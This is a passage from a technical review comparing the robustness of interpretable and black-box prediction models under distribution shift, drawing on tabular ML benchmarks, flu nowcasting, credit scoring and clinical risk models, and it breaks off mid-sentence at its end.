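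The other is that the result depends on the chosen targets. Averaged over all the targets in each setting, XGBoost is more accurate than logistic regression in 20 of the 22 settings, but its accuracy drops less in only 11. Logistic regression has the smaller drop in 10, and one setting is a tie. XGBoost is less accurate in two settings, but one of these results, for income models trained in California, is probably due to a misprint, since XGBoost's printed average there is about five points below those of the other tree ensembles. The next table omits that setting and shows XGBoost's average lead in percentage points.

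| Data | Settings | Main kind of shift | Lead on source | Lead on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income across states | 3 | Concept | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Insurance across states | 4 | Concept | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Moving house across states | 4 | Concept | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Taxi rides across cities | 2 | Concept (tied in one) | 6.3 | −0.7 |
| Accidents across states | 4 | Covariate in three | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| Insurance in later years | 2 | Covariate | 2.9 | 3.2 |
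| Income, younger to older | 2 | Covariate | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The mathematical results predict roughly this pattern. XGBoost's lead shrinks in all four groups where concept shift dominates, and it holds or grows in the other three. Across the 13 settings in the first four rows, the lead falls by just over half, from 2.9 points to 1.3, but XGBoost usually stays ahead. In terms of the transfer coefficient A, the extra structure that XGBoost learns seems to become less useful but, in most cases, not harmful.

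The results don't fit the theory perfectly. When the accident models are trained in Texas, concept shift dominates, yet XGBoost's lead grows from 0.2 to 9.9 points. The 21 settings also share many targets, so they are far from independent.

Most sources in WhyShift have many targets, so we can also use it to test whether interpretable models degrade more predictably. The results suggest that they do not, because logistic regression's accuracy varies more from place to place than XGBoost's in 14 of the 19 settings with several targets and no apparent misprint. The difference is largest for accident models trained in California, where the standard deviation of accuracy across states is 15.4 points for logistic regression and 7.6 for XGBoost.

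XGBoost also has higher worst-case accuracy than logistic regression in 13 of the 16 settings for which Liu and colleagues report results on the worst target. Logistic regression does better in the other three, all income settings, by at most 0.4 points. For the accident models trained in California, logistic regression's accuracy in the worst state is 44.9%, compared with 65.6% for XGBoost.

A readable model did prove useful for finding where predictions differ between populations. Liu and colleagues fitted one model to Californians and another to Puerto Ricans, then trained a shallow decision tree to predict where the two models' predictions would differ. With XGBoost as the underlying model, the tree identified college-educated people who work roughly full time in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Adding 250 Puerto Rican cases from this group to the training data raised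 accuracy more than adding 250 random Puerto Rican cases. The researchers tested this with five methods, from logistic regression to XGBoost. The procedure needs some outcome data from the target population, but the prediction model itself doesn't have to be readable.

### Accuracy on the line

In 2021 Miller and colleagues described a pattern that they called "accuracy on the line". When they plotted many models' accuracy on the target against their accuracy on the source, the points fell close to a straight line:

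target accuracy = a + b × source accuracy.

The constants a and b depend on the shift but not on the model. If the pattern held exactly with a positive slope b, the model that is more accurate on the source would always be more accurate on the target, which would settle much of the argument about simple models. With a slope of 0.8, for example, a flexible model's 8-point lead would shrink to 6.4 points. The simple model's accuracy would drop less, but it would still be less accurate than the flexible model. With a slope above 1, the flexible model would also have the smaller drop.

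Robustness also can't help choose between two models on the line that perform almost equally well on the source, because they would also perform almost equally well on the target. An interpretable model is more robust in the strong sense only if it lies above the line.

On the other hand, the pattern would make degradation very predictable. A hospital could take a few models whose results at the target are known, fit a line through those results, and use it to estimate any other model's accuracy there. This would work equally well for interpretable and black-box models.

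Liu and colleagues tested the pattern in their seven settings by plotting every configuration of the 22 algorithms and measuring the fit with R², the share of the variation in target accuracy that the line accounts for. R² was 0.84 for the artificial covariate shift from younger to older people and 0.75 for insurance coverage in 2017. In the five settings with more concept shift, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.51.

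The mathematical results suggest why the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy weakens under concept shift. Some of the patterns that the more accurate models have learned no longer hold, and how much accuracy each model loses depends on which patterns it learned.

However, the fit doesn't depend only on the amount of concept shift. The taxi data have the highest share of concept shift, 100%, but an R² of 0.51, while the accident data have a share of 60% and the lowest R², 0.04. The figures also include badly tuned configurations, which may perform poorly on both source and target and so strengthen the correlation. Among the well-tuned models that a hospital would consider, source accuracy could predict target accuracy even less well.

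### TableShift and the frequency of the outcome

Gardner and colleagues found a stronger relationship between source and target accuracy in TableShift, their benchmark of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, with a correlation of 0.81 across all tasks and 19 methods. The shifts include new regions, schools, types of insurance and levels of poverty. For the best boosted-tree model, the drop in accuracy ranges from 1.25 points for predicting income in another region to 34.49 points for predicting whether pupils at other schools will answer the next question correctly.

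Because the correlation pools all the tasks, it is weaker evidence than it seems for choosing between models. If some tasks are easy on both source and target data and others are hard on both, the pooled figures will correlate even if, within each task, the best model on the source is no better than the rest on the target. TableShift also provides only indirect evidence about interpretable models, because its 19 methods are boosted trees, neural networks and robustness training methods, with no linear or additive models. No method consistently beat the ordinary baselines of boosted trees and a standard neural network.

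The change in the outcome's frequency best accounts for the differences. Together with source accuracy, it explains 99% of the variation in target accuracy. Methods designed to cope with label shift did not remove the effect. The relationship could make drops in accuracy easier to forecast, because a hospital often knows how many of its patients die even if it has no patient-level data suitable for testing a model. But the 99% figure describes a fit to the same 15 tasks, and a forecast for a new task might be much less accurate.

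One benchmark's explanation is label shift and the other's is concept shift, but the two overlap. In the WhyShift income data, 41.1% of Californians earn over $50,000, compared with 10.6% of Puerto Ricans. Suppose the mix of jobs, hours and education among high earners is the same in both places, and the mix among low earners is too, so that only the share of high earners differs. By Bayes' theorem, a person whose characteristics imply a 50% chance of a high income in California would then have only about a 15% chance in Puerto Rico. The relation between inputs and outcome has changed, so the three-step calculation would count this label shift as concept shift.

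Predicting a low income for everyone in Puerto Rico would be 89.4% accurate, while the best of the 22 algorithms averaged 73.6%. Logistic regression's lead of 1.5 points over XGBoost is much smaller than the accuracy both models lose by predicting too many high earners. Correcting for the frequency of high earners in Puerto Rico might improve either model far more than switching to the other would.

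### Interpretable methods compared with one another

Logistic regression is often not the most accurate interpretable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Nine methods predicted numerical outcomes on 137 of the datasets, and seven predicted yes-or-no outcomes on the other 79. Besides ordinary cross-validation, the researchers ran out-of-sample tests that simulate covariate or label shift by making the distribution of the test data diverge from that of the training data.

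Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression generally performed best on numerical outcomes. An explainable boosting machine is an additive model, which learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so a reader can inspect each curve. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data. For these outcomes, properties of a dataset, such as how linear it is, helped predict which method would perform best. For yes-or-no outcomes, the methods had no stable ranking, and the dataset's properties were little help in predicting the best one. Methods that explicitly search for sparse models took significantly longer to train.

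The study includes no black-box models, so it can't show whether readable models are more robust. Its simulated shifts are also a limited test, since dividing up one dataset can't introduce another hospital's testing habits or a missing variable that behaves differently elsewhere. Billa and colleagues define "interpretable" more broadly than this report does, and include k-nearest neighbors, which predicts from the most similar past cases and has no compact structure to read.

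Still, the results for numerical outcomes suggest that WhyShift may underrate interpretable models by representing them mainly with logistic regression. An additive model could capture much of the curvature that a linear model misses while leaving out complicated interactions, which might be less stable. Testing this would require comparing additive models with boosted trees on natural shifts, but WhyShift's original 22 algorithms include no additive model.

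### Tabular foundation models

Recent tests of distribution shift have mostly examined a new kind of black box, the tabular foundation model. This is a large neural network trained in advance on a huge number of datasets, many of them artificial. A user gives it a table of past cases along with new ones, and it predicts the new cases' outcomes without further training. These models are even harder to interpret than boosted-tree ensembles, so if opacity itself made models fragile, we might expect them to do especially badly under shift.

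In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine such models on three TableShift tasks. AUROC fell by between 0.003 and 0.060, and models that scored higher on the source data tended to score higher on the target data. However, on a home-loan task where the frequency of repayment changes, two versions of TabICL had middling scores on the source but the highest on the target. The researchers did not test linear models or boosted trees for comparison.

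The home-loan task also shows how much the choice of metric matters. Gardner and colleagues found that a boosted-tree model lost 22.58 percentage points of accuracy on it, while the foundation models lost at most 0.06 in AUROC. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but the contrast makes sense because AUROC measures only ranking, which label shift can leave almost intact even when it makes the old cutoff badly wrong. Someone who knew the new repayment rate could then recover much of the lost accuracy by moving the cutoff, with either an interpretable model or a black box.

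In *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) compared TabPFN v2, an earlier foundation model, with tree ensembles and neural networks on nine datasets from WhyShift and TableShift. XGBoost did best. Its lead over TabPFN v2 was smaller under covariate shift than under concept shift, the reverse of the pattern for logistic regression, so concept shift does not always help the weaker model. The researchers recommend TabPFN v2 mainly for small datasets with covariate shift and balanced outcomes.

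Developers can also train a black-box model on examples of distribution shift. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, trained a foundation model on artificial datasets in which causal relations shift over time. The user labels each case with its period, and the model extrapolates the trend. On 18 datasets that change over time, 10 of them real, its accuracy averaged 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the strongest of the other methods tested, which included boosted trees. Restriction protects a model by leaving out relations that may change, whereas this model tries to predict how they will change, which requires data from several past periods and a trend that continues.

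*Beyond IID* (2026) introduces BeyondArena, the broadest recent comparison that includes a linear model. It covers 142 datasets and 11 models, including linear or logistic regression, tree ensembles, conventional neural networks and three foundation models. Depending on how people would use the predictions, the test cases are a random sample, come from a later period, or belong to groups absent from the training data, such as new hospitals or countries.

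Foundation models do well on datasets with up to 100,000 training cases, but fall behind on larger datasets and on new groups. In both settings, tree ensembles and conventional neural networks perform best, ahead of the linear baseline. When the researchers accounted for dataset size, foundation models were no longer at a significant disadvantage on data from a later period, but they still were on new groups.

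The choice of test cases can also change which model looks best. For two datasets with groups, the researchers repeated the comparison with randomly chosen test cases. The agreement between the new and original rankings was only 0.49 for one dataset and 0.60 for the other, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. This supports Lin and colleagues' advice to hold out whole hospitals when comparing models.

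## Tests of extrapolation and forecasting

Most of the benchmark tests applied models trained in one place to data from another. Other researchers have tested models on cases that lie outside the range of the training data or come from a later period, and some of the best-known evidence for simple models comes from this work.

### Predicting unfamiliar materials

A chemist looking for a new alloy needs predictions for materials unlike the ones that people have already measured. Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*, simulated this problem with nine datasets of 158 to 4,175 cases. Six concern materials and chemistry, such as the melting points of compounds and the strength of concrete. The other three concern the weight of fish, the noise of aircraft wings and the age of abalone, a shellfish. For each dataset, the researchers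 went through these steps:

1. They sorted similar cases into between 3 and 10 clusters.
2. They assigned each whole cluster at random to a training, validation or test set.
3. They raised the inputs to various powers or took logarithms, and multiplied two to five of the results together. After 500,000 random attempts, they kept the product that correlated best with the outcome in the validation set.
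4. On the training set, they fitted a straight line from that single product to the outcome. They also trained two black boxes on the original inputs: a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a small neural network.

They repeated this for ten different splits and for ten random splits in which the test cases resembled the training cases. The table shows the median error, scaled so that 0 is perfect and 1 is the error from predicting the test set's average for every case.

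| Test cases | One-feature line | Black boxes | Comparisons the line won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.67 | 0.33 | 13% |
| Held-out clusters | 0.81 | 0.77 | About 40% |

The interpretable linear model's error rises by 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the black-box models, but the linear model is still slightly less accurate in the typical case. Neither kind of model extrapolates well. The black-box models' error of 0.77 means that they explain about 41% of the variation in the outcome when extrapolating, compared with 89% on random test cases.

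The line almost always performed best on two datasets, fish weight and the heat capacity of molecules. For fish, the best formula multiplies the square of one length by the logarithm of width and the square root of the ratio of height to another length. It correlates closely with weight across the whole dataset (r² = 0.98). As in the y = x² example, a short formula with the right shape extrapolates well, while a random forest can't predict a weight above the highest in its training data.

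Lin and colleagues point out that a model is "linear" only relative to a fixed set of inputs, and the fish formula is a curve in terms of length. The experiment is therefore better evidence for short formulas with well-chosen features than for straight lines. Some short formulas are also hard to understand. The one for the band gap, an electronic property of crystals, raises an average count of electrons to the fourth power and multiplies it by a cubed ratio, and its r² is only 0.39.

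The design also favored the interpretable linear model in two ways. First, the researchers chose its formula using the validation clusters, which in effect selected it for transfer to new clusters, while the black boxes learned only from the training set. When the black boxes also received the engineered feature, their extrapolation improved or stayed the same in most cases. Second, the black boxes ran on default settings. Muckley and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that tuning often improves accuracy within the training range at the expense of extrapolation, but they could have tuned the black boxes on the same validation clusters they used to choose the formula. However, limiting the linear model to one feature put it at a severe disadvantage, and a formula with three or four terms might have won more often.

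Stronger black boxes stayed ahead of a linear model on new groups in the BeyondArena benchmark.

### Google Flu Trends and last week's figure

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the percentage of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but the figures arrive at least a week late. In 2008 Google began to estimate the current week's figure from people's searches. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) describe in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* how Google's engineers picked 45 search terms from 50 million candidates. In a test on 2007–08, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. The model then missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009, which came outside the usual season. Google raised the number of terms to about 160, and the new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September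 2013. After two more updates, Google shut the service down in 2015.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a recency rule with no parameters, which predicts that this week's percentage will equal last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. The test unfairly favored the rule because it used the CDC's final figures, which the agency revises for weeks after their release. With the figures as first released, the errors were 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google. A regression on last week's percentage alone, refitted every week, did slightly better than the rule, with an error of 0.24.

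Google's original model was a weighted sum of search terms, so this is not really a victory for a transparent model over a black box. Outsiders couldn't read the model mainly because Google kept the terms secret. A list of 45 weights is long, but it is much closer to a scoring system than to a deep network.

### Adaptation is not the same as readability

In a reply, Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence*, argues that the rule won because it adapts quickly and not because it is simple. A little algebra shows how this works. Suppose the weekly figure is a constant average plus independent noise with variance σ², and the average suddenly jumps by δ. A model that keeps predicting the old average then has a mean squared error of

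σ² + δ²

in every later week until somebody refits it. The recency rule misses the jump once. After that, its error is the difference between two weeks' noise, so its mean squared error is

2σ².

The rule is therefore better after any jump larger than σ, the typical size of the noise. In a stable period, its squared error is twice that of the model that predicts the average.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues' own results support Castle. They also tried a rule that uses the previous year's figure instead of the previous week's. It is just as easy to understand, but it missed the swine flu and had an error of 0.73 points, nearly twice Google's.

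Models that adapt and use more data can beat the recency rule. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, built a model that combines search terms with past flu reports and refitted it every week on the previous two years of data. The table gives average absolute errors from March 2009 to July 2015 as multiples of the recency rule's error.

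| Method | Refitted weekly | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | No | 1.83 |
| Earlier model by Santillana and others, using search terms | Yes | 1.05 |
| Recency rule | Nothing to fit | 1.00 |
| Regression on the last three reports | Yes | 0.93 |
| The same regression plus Google's estimate | Yes | 0.89 |
| ARGO | Yes | 0.65 |

So Google Flu Trends was a weak baseline, and a better search-based model, ARGO, was already available when Katsikopoulos and colleagues ran their test. ARGO is a sparse linear model that uses an average of 14 of its 100 search terms each week. Its success is evidence for frequent refitting and combining data sources, but not for using black-box models.

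A black box can adapt too, and Google's search data remained useful when they were regularly recalibrated. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, trained a random forest to correct Google's estimates using recent estimates and the last three flu reports. The correction reduced the mean squared error by 44% overall, and by 80% in the 2012–13 season, when Google's estimates were worst. The corrected estimates were closer to the final figures than the CDC's first release, which came out about a week later. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports that adding Google's estimates to a constantly updated model of past flu levels reduced its error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on the length of the training period.

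The recency rule also underpredicts growth. In Castle's COVID-19 example, if cases double every week, the rule always predicts half the true figure. Broader comparisons of forecasting methods have had mixed results. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a review of 97 comparisons in which complex methods increased error by 27% on average, while Castle notes that the winner of the M4 forecasting competition combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a classic method that gives recent data more weight.

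### Equal weights and small samples

The argument for crude rules dates back at least to 1979, when the psychologist Robyn Dawes published *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. The paper compared regression with rules that put every predictor on the same scale and add them up. Experts choose the predictors and decide whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but nobody estimates any weights. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the outcomes. The regression figures come from cases that the researchers had not used for fitting.

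| Prediction | Cases | Predictors | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights work because moderate changes in the weights barely change the predictions. If two predictors are uncorrelated, for example, a score that gives the first double weight still has a correlation of 0.80 with one that gives the second double weight. Weights estimated from a small sample also pick up noise. Dawes estimates that regression and equal weights perform equally well at roughly 15 or 20 cases per predictor. Regression clearly won on the psychiatric data, which had 78 cases per predictor, while the data on grades had only nine.

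Sample size and hand-chosen features are therefore crucial to Dawes's result. He acknowledges the role of the features, arguing that people are good at selecting predictors but bad at combining them. The comparison doesn't involve black boxes or a distribution shift, since the new cases came from the same populations as the old ones. Lin and colleagues caution that this literature alone can't show that linear models do better in new environments. Equal weights are unaffected by small chance differences in the predictors' importance in the source data, but they offer no protection when a predictor's relationship with the outcome reverses.

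### Hand's argument about drift

In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) argues that simple models capture the broad patterns in a dataset and that complex ones add finer patterns, which are less likely to last. If the population changes, the small advantage that a complex model showed in testing may disappear.

To show that the advantage is small, Hand compared linear discriminant analysis, an early method that separates classes with a straight boundary, with the best published method on ten randomly selected datasets. The linear method achieved between 85% and 100% of the best method's improvement over always guessing the most common class. Jerome Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, read the same figures differently. The linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best one in six of the ten datasets, and nearly six times as many in one (8.3% against 1.4%).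 Friedman points out that if a post office's zip code reader makes twice as many mistakes, misdirected mail costs the post office twice as much.

Hand's evidence on drift comes from a British bank's personal loans between 1993 and 1997. He trained a linear classifier and a decision tree on 2,500 early customers and tracked both models' errors on the tens of thousands who followed. The tree started out ahead, but its lead began to shrink at around the 40,000th customer. These were two-year loans, and the bank had to wait for them to end before it knew who had repaid. By then it would have been considering roughly its 40,000th customer, so the tree's lead would have started to shrink just as the bank began to use it.

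This example shows neatly why delays matter, but it is a single case. If the overall default rate of 8.86% applied to the training sample, the tree learned from only about 220 bad loans. A single tree also represents modern black-box models poorly, and a small one would count as interpretable. Hand reports that the tree's lead over the linear model shrank, but not that the linear model overtook it.

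Friedman agreed that drift is a serious problem but saw no reason to think older methods are less vulnerable to it. Most modern methods have a setting that controls how closely they fit the training data, and a developer who expects drift can choose a looser fit than ordinary validation would suggest. Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, accepted this but added that a developer who can't tell how much looser the fit should be has no reason to expect the modern method to do better. Robert Stine (2006), in *Comment*, had hoped for more real examples of complex models failing. Hand answered that critics could respond to any such example by building an even more elaborate model that handles that particular drift.

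Single cases are a poor way to compare the robustness of interpretable and black-box models. WhyShift provides a better test by applying ordinary tuning to many methods across many shifts. In its results, the more complex models' lead usually shrank but did not disappear.

*Elaboration on Two Points* (Holte, 2006) describes cost curves, which plot a classifier's expected cost for every combination of outcome frequency and cost of errors. On Japanese credit data, a one-split tree has a lower expected cost than a full tree for some combinations and a higher one for others. A lender that expects only these factors to change can use the plot to choose between the trees, without assuming that the simpler one is more robust. Holte concedes that the method doesn't cover shifts within a class, such as a change in the characteristics of defaulters.

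Other changes may make every model inaccurate. Stine helped a company predict which job applicants would succeed, and had to wait two years for the outcomes. By then the economy and the applicants had changed. The company had also rearranged its application form to emphasize the questions the model relied on, which probably changed what the answers meant. Stine doubts that any model would have predicted well under these conditions.

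Ross Gayler, who worked in credit scoring, writes in *Comment* (2006) that the oldest data behind a new model are often three years old when a lender starts using it, and that the lender may then use it for another three years or more. Practitioners therefore tend to leave out interactions between predictors unless they have a reason to expect them to last. As a compromise, Gayler suggests fitting a linear model first, then training a tree to predict its remaining errors. He gives no test results for this hybrid, but its two parts are separate, so a lender could track the tree's corrections and drop them once they stopped helping.

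## Clinical prediction models followed over time and across hospitals

Medicine has some of the longest records of how prediction models perform after development, because hospitals usually know within weeks whether a patient has died or developed a complication, and many send these outcomes to national registries. A lender, by comparison, may wait years to find out who will repay a loan.

EuroSCORE is an interpretable score that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its results on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, but only 2.8% of patients died. The score still ranked patients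 by risk about as well as before, and its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

Surgeons may have become more willing to operate on high-risk patients as anesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved. A fixed formula accounts for sicker patients but not for better care, so its predicted risk of death rose while deaths fell. The formula became outdated even though anyone could read it.

### Calibration slope and intercept

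EuroSCORE's problem was calibration, which researchers usually summarize with two numbers. They convert risks to odds (a risk of 10% is odds of 1 to 9), take logarithms, and fit a line:

log(observed odds) = a + b × log(predicted odds).

A perfectly calibrated model has a calibration slope (b) of 1 and a calibration intercept (a) of 0. As *Perioperative risk scores* explains, a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are not extreme enough. Researchers usually estimate the intercept with the slope fixed at 1, so that a negative intercept means the predictions are too high overall and a positive one means they are too low.

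Suppose a model sorts patients into two groups of equal size and predicts a risk of 10% for one and 90% for the other.

| Problem | Observed risk, first group | Observed risk, second group | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| Predictions too extreme | 25% | 75% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Predictions too high | 5.3% | 81.8% | 1 | −0.69 |

In the last row, the true odds are half the predicted odds in both groups, and −0.69 is the logarithm of one half. The model ranks the groups correctly in every row, so its AUROC is the same in all three. The errors are also easy to correct once they have been measured. In the second row, halving the log odds changes a prediction of 10% to 25% and one of 90% to 75%.

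### Heart surgery in the UK

*Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* (Dong, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared readable and black-box models on 227,087 operations at 42 UK hospitals. The mortality rate was 2.76%. The researchers trained five models on operations from 2012 to 2016 and tested them, without updating them, on every month from January 2017 to March 2019. All five used the inputs of EuroSCORE II, a logistic score whose developers set its weights in 2012. The researchers also tested EuroSCORE II itself for comparison.

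Their main measure is the geometric mean of five others: AUROC, calibration, the overall error of the predicted probabilities, a score for how well the model identifies the patients who die, and an estimate of the benefit of acting on its predictions. Higher is better. The table gives two estimates of the decline. One comes from a straight line fitted to all 27 months, converted here to a loss over two years. The other compares the first three months of 2017 with the first three months of 2019.

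| Model | Starting score | Two-year loss, fitted line | Loss, early 2017 to early 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.755 | 0.017 | 0.029 |
| Random forest | 0.753 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| Logistic regression | 0.742 | 0.017 | 0.021 |
| Neural network | 0.741 | 0.020 | 0.027 |
| Support vector machine | 0.658 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| EuroSCORE II | 0.484 | 0.020 | 0.014 |

On the fitted lines, logistic regression and the random forest decline at almost the same rate. The direct comparison is more favorable to logistic regression, with XGBoost's lead over it falling from 0.014 to 0.006 and the neural network dropping from just ahead of it to just behind. Boosted trees' lead shrank in a similar way under concept shift in the WhyShift benchmark. XGBoost still has the highest score at the end on both versions.

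These differences are small. Dong and colleagues report very narrow intervals, such as 0.728 to 0.729 for XGBoost's score over the whole test period, but these show how precisely they estimated the average score across 1,000 resamples of the data. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.005 across resamples. XGBoost's advantage of 0.001 over the random forest therefore means very little, and its advantage of 0.011 over logistic regression is less certain than the intervals suggest.

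The combined score also hides opposite patterns in calibration and AUROC. Logistic regression was the only model whose calibration did not get significantly worse, but its AUROC fell by about 0.022 over two years, compared with 0.009 for the random forest. Its calibration advantage has almost no practical importance, since its average calibration error on the fitted lines rose from 1.02% to 1.03%, while the random forest's rose from 0.97% to 1.08%.

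EuroSCORE II has the steepest fitted decline but the smallest loss in the direct comparison, so it is unclear how fast its performance declined. Its low starting score is also suspicious because it depends partly on a calibration error of 36%. EuroSCORE II's predictions averaged about 3% and about 3% of patients died, so the average gap between predicted and observed risk can't be more than about 6%. The researchers may have scored a rescaled version of the predictions. Rescaling would not affect AUROC, and on that measure EuroSCORE II reached 0.800 over the test period, not far below the new logistic regression's 0.819.

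Both of those models are logistic and use the same inputs, so interpretability can't explain the difference between them. The new model's small advantage seems more likely to come from its training on recent UK patients. All the models did worse at about the same times, including late 2017 and early 2019, when the mix of operations or their urgency changed sharply.

### Kidney injury and the conflicting evidence on calibration

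A longer study found nearly the reverse for calibration. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict which patients would develop sudden kidney damage in hospital. They trained the models on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on each of the next nine years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients, with an AUROC of roughly 0.75, but all came to overestimate risk. This overestimation grew year by year in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network.

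Over the period, the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If nothing else had changed, the true odds for every patient would have fallen by about a fifth, and a prediction of 20% should have become about 16.5%. Such a change affects all well-calibrated models in roughly the same way, so it can explain why they all overpredicted but not why the regressions overpredicted more. Davis and colleagues link the differences between methods to changes in how the predictors related to kidney injury.

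A regression can be wrong even about the part of the relation that it includes, so it can lose more accuracy than a flexible model. The theory of restricted models might lead us to expect the opposite, since the flexible models had learned more structure that could go out of date. But if a regression gives one weight to a drug that is dangerous only for frail patients, its predictions will become too high when doctors start to prescribe the drug more widely. A random forest that has learned the interaction between the drug and frailty may stay accurate.

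*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis that covers the same kidney models, adds a second outcome, death within 30 days of admission. For this outcome too, the random forest and neural network drifted less than most of the regressions. The exception was logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights during training. This model drifted about as little as the random forest. It is as readable as an ordinary logistic regression, so in this case the fitting method affected drift more than readability did.

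Other studies report that logistic regression kept its calibration better. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (Alabi, Akinpeloye and colleagues, 2025) reviews comparisons for chronic diseases and related outcomes. In one of these, Iwagami and colleagues compared models that predict unplanned readmission within 30 days, using about 75,000 admissions to 38 Japanese hospitals. They developed the models on data from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on data from 2018 and 2019. The table gives the calibration slopes for this comparison and three others in the review.

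| Outcome | Logistic regression | Black-box models |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission, Japan | About 1 | 0.88 to 0.93 (tree ensembles) |
| Type 1 or type 2 diabetes, UK | 0.90 | 0.98 (boosted trees), 1.00 (neural network), 1.41 (random forest) |
| Death within a year on dialysis | 1.57 | 1.15 (boosted trees) |
| Emergency visits, Colombia | 12.23 | 1.20 (boosted trees) |

Logistic regression clearly has the better slope only in the Japanese data, and even there boosted trees had the lowest overall error in predicted probabilities. In the UK comparison by Lynam and colleagues, which had only 1,464 patients, logistic regression's slope was closer to 1 than the random forest's but further from 1 than those of the boosted trees and the neural network.

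Alabi and colleagues describe the large slope in the dialysis study, by Peng and colleagues, as severe overestimation, but a slope above 1 means that the predictions were too close to the average. The figure also seems to come from internal validation, in which case it isn't evidence about a shift. The Colombian model, from Hernández-Arango and colleagues, gave almost everyone the same prediction, and its slope of 12.23 is so large that it probably reflects a fault in the fitting. At that slope, two patients with predicted risks of 5% and 6% would actually differ more than tenfold in their odds of an emergency visit.

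Alabi and colleagues also cite two studies in which black-box models transferred better to other patients. Chen and colleagues developed models to predict death from heart failure on one US intensive-care database and tested them on another. XGBoost had the calibration slope closest to 1, while logistic regression and an established heart-failure score were poorly calibrated. Hui and colleagues predicted kidney failure in Chinese patients with XGBoost and with Cox regression, a standard readable model for the time until an event. The two did about equally well on the development data, but XGBoost did better on the external patients. The theory gave a reason to prefer the simpler model in such a near-tie, but choosing it here would have meant worse predictions for the external patients.

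These results don't support a general rule that either type of model stays better calibrated. The outcome, the sample size and the use of a penalty seem to matter at least as much as the type of model.

### From one hospital to another

Moving a model to a new hospital can cause larger changes than a few years at the same one. Van Calster and colleagues describe tests of a model that predicts death among hospital patients with COVID-19, on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, the number of deaths was 65% of what the model predicted, and the calibration slope was 0.50. From the variation among the groups, researchers calculated where the results for a new group would probably fall:

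| Measure | Average | Likely range in a new group |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| Observed deaths ÷ predicted deaths | 0.65 | 0.23 to 1.89 |
| Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |

A hospital that knew all 24 results would still have had little idea whether the model would predict too many deaths or too few. It might have predicted over four times as many deaths as occurred there, or only about half as many. Its predictions would almost certainly have been too extreme, though, so the hospital could have corrected for that in advance.

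As with the sepsis models, part of the drop in performance at a new site comes from the patients rather than the model. In a test of 104 models for heart disease, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in data from clinical trials. Trials select similar patients, whose risks are harder to tell apart. After researchers adjusted for this, the median rose to 0.68, which suggests that patient selection caused about a third of the fall.

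Models with fewer inputs may transfer more easily to new hospitals. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a review of models for predicting kidney injury a day or two ahead, concludes that a small set of inputs and local recalibration matter more for transfer than the complexity of the method. One of its main examples is a random forest with 20 inputs, still a black box, that transferred moderately well to five Chinese hospitals and improved when researchers refitted it locally. The review also includes a boosted-tree model for intensive care that kept an AUROC above 0.80 at other sites and in later years. The conclusion rests mostly on comparisons across studies with different patients rather than on tests that varied only the number of inputs.

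*An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports a random forest for thyroid cancer that kept an AUROC of nearly 0.90 at a second site. Its calibration slope there was only 0.304, and the site had 61% as many events as the model predicted.

The way developers fit a readable model can change its durability a great deal. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, predicted suicide attempts among mental health patients at Mass General Brigham, a large US health system, from about 100 features of their medical records. They compared several ways of choosing the weights of a logistic regression:

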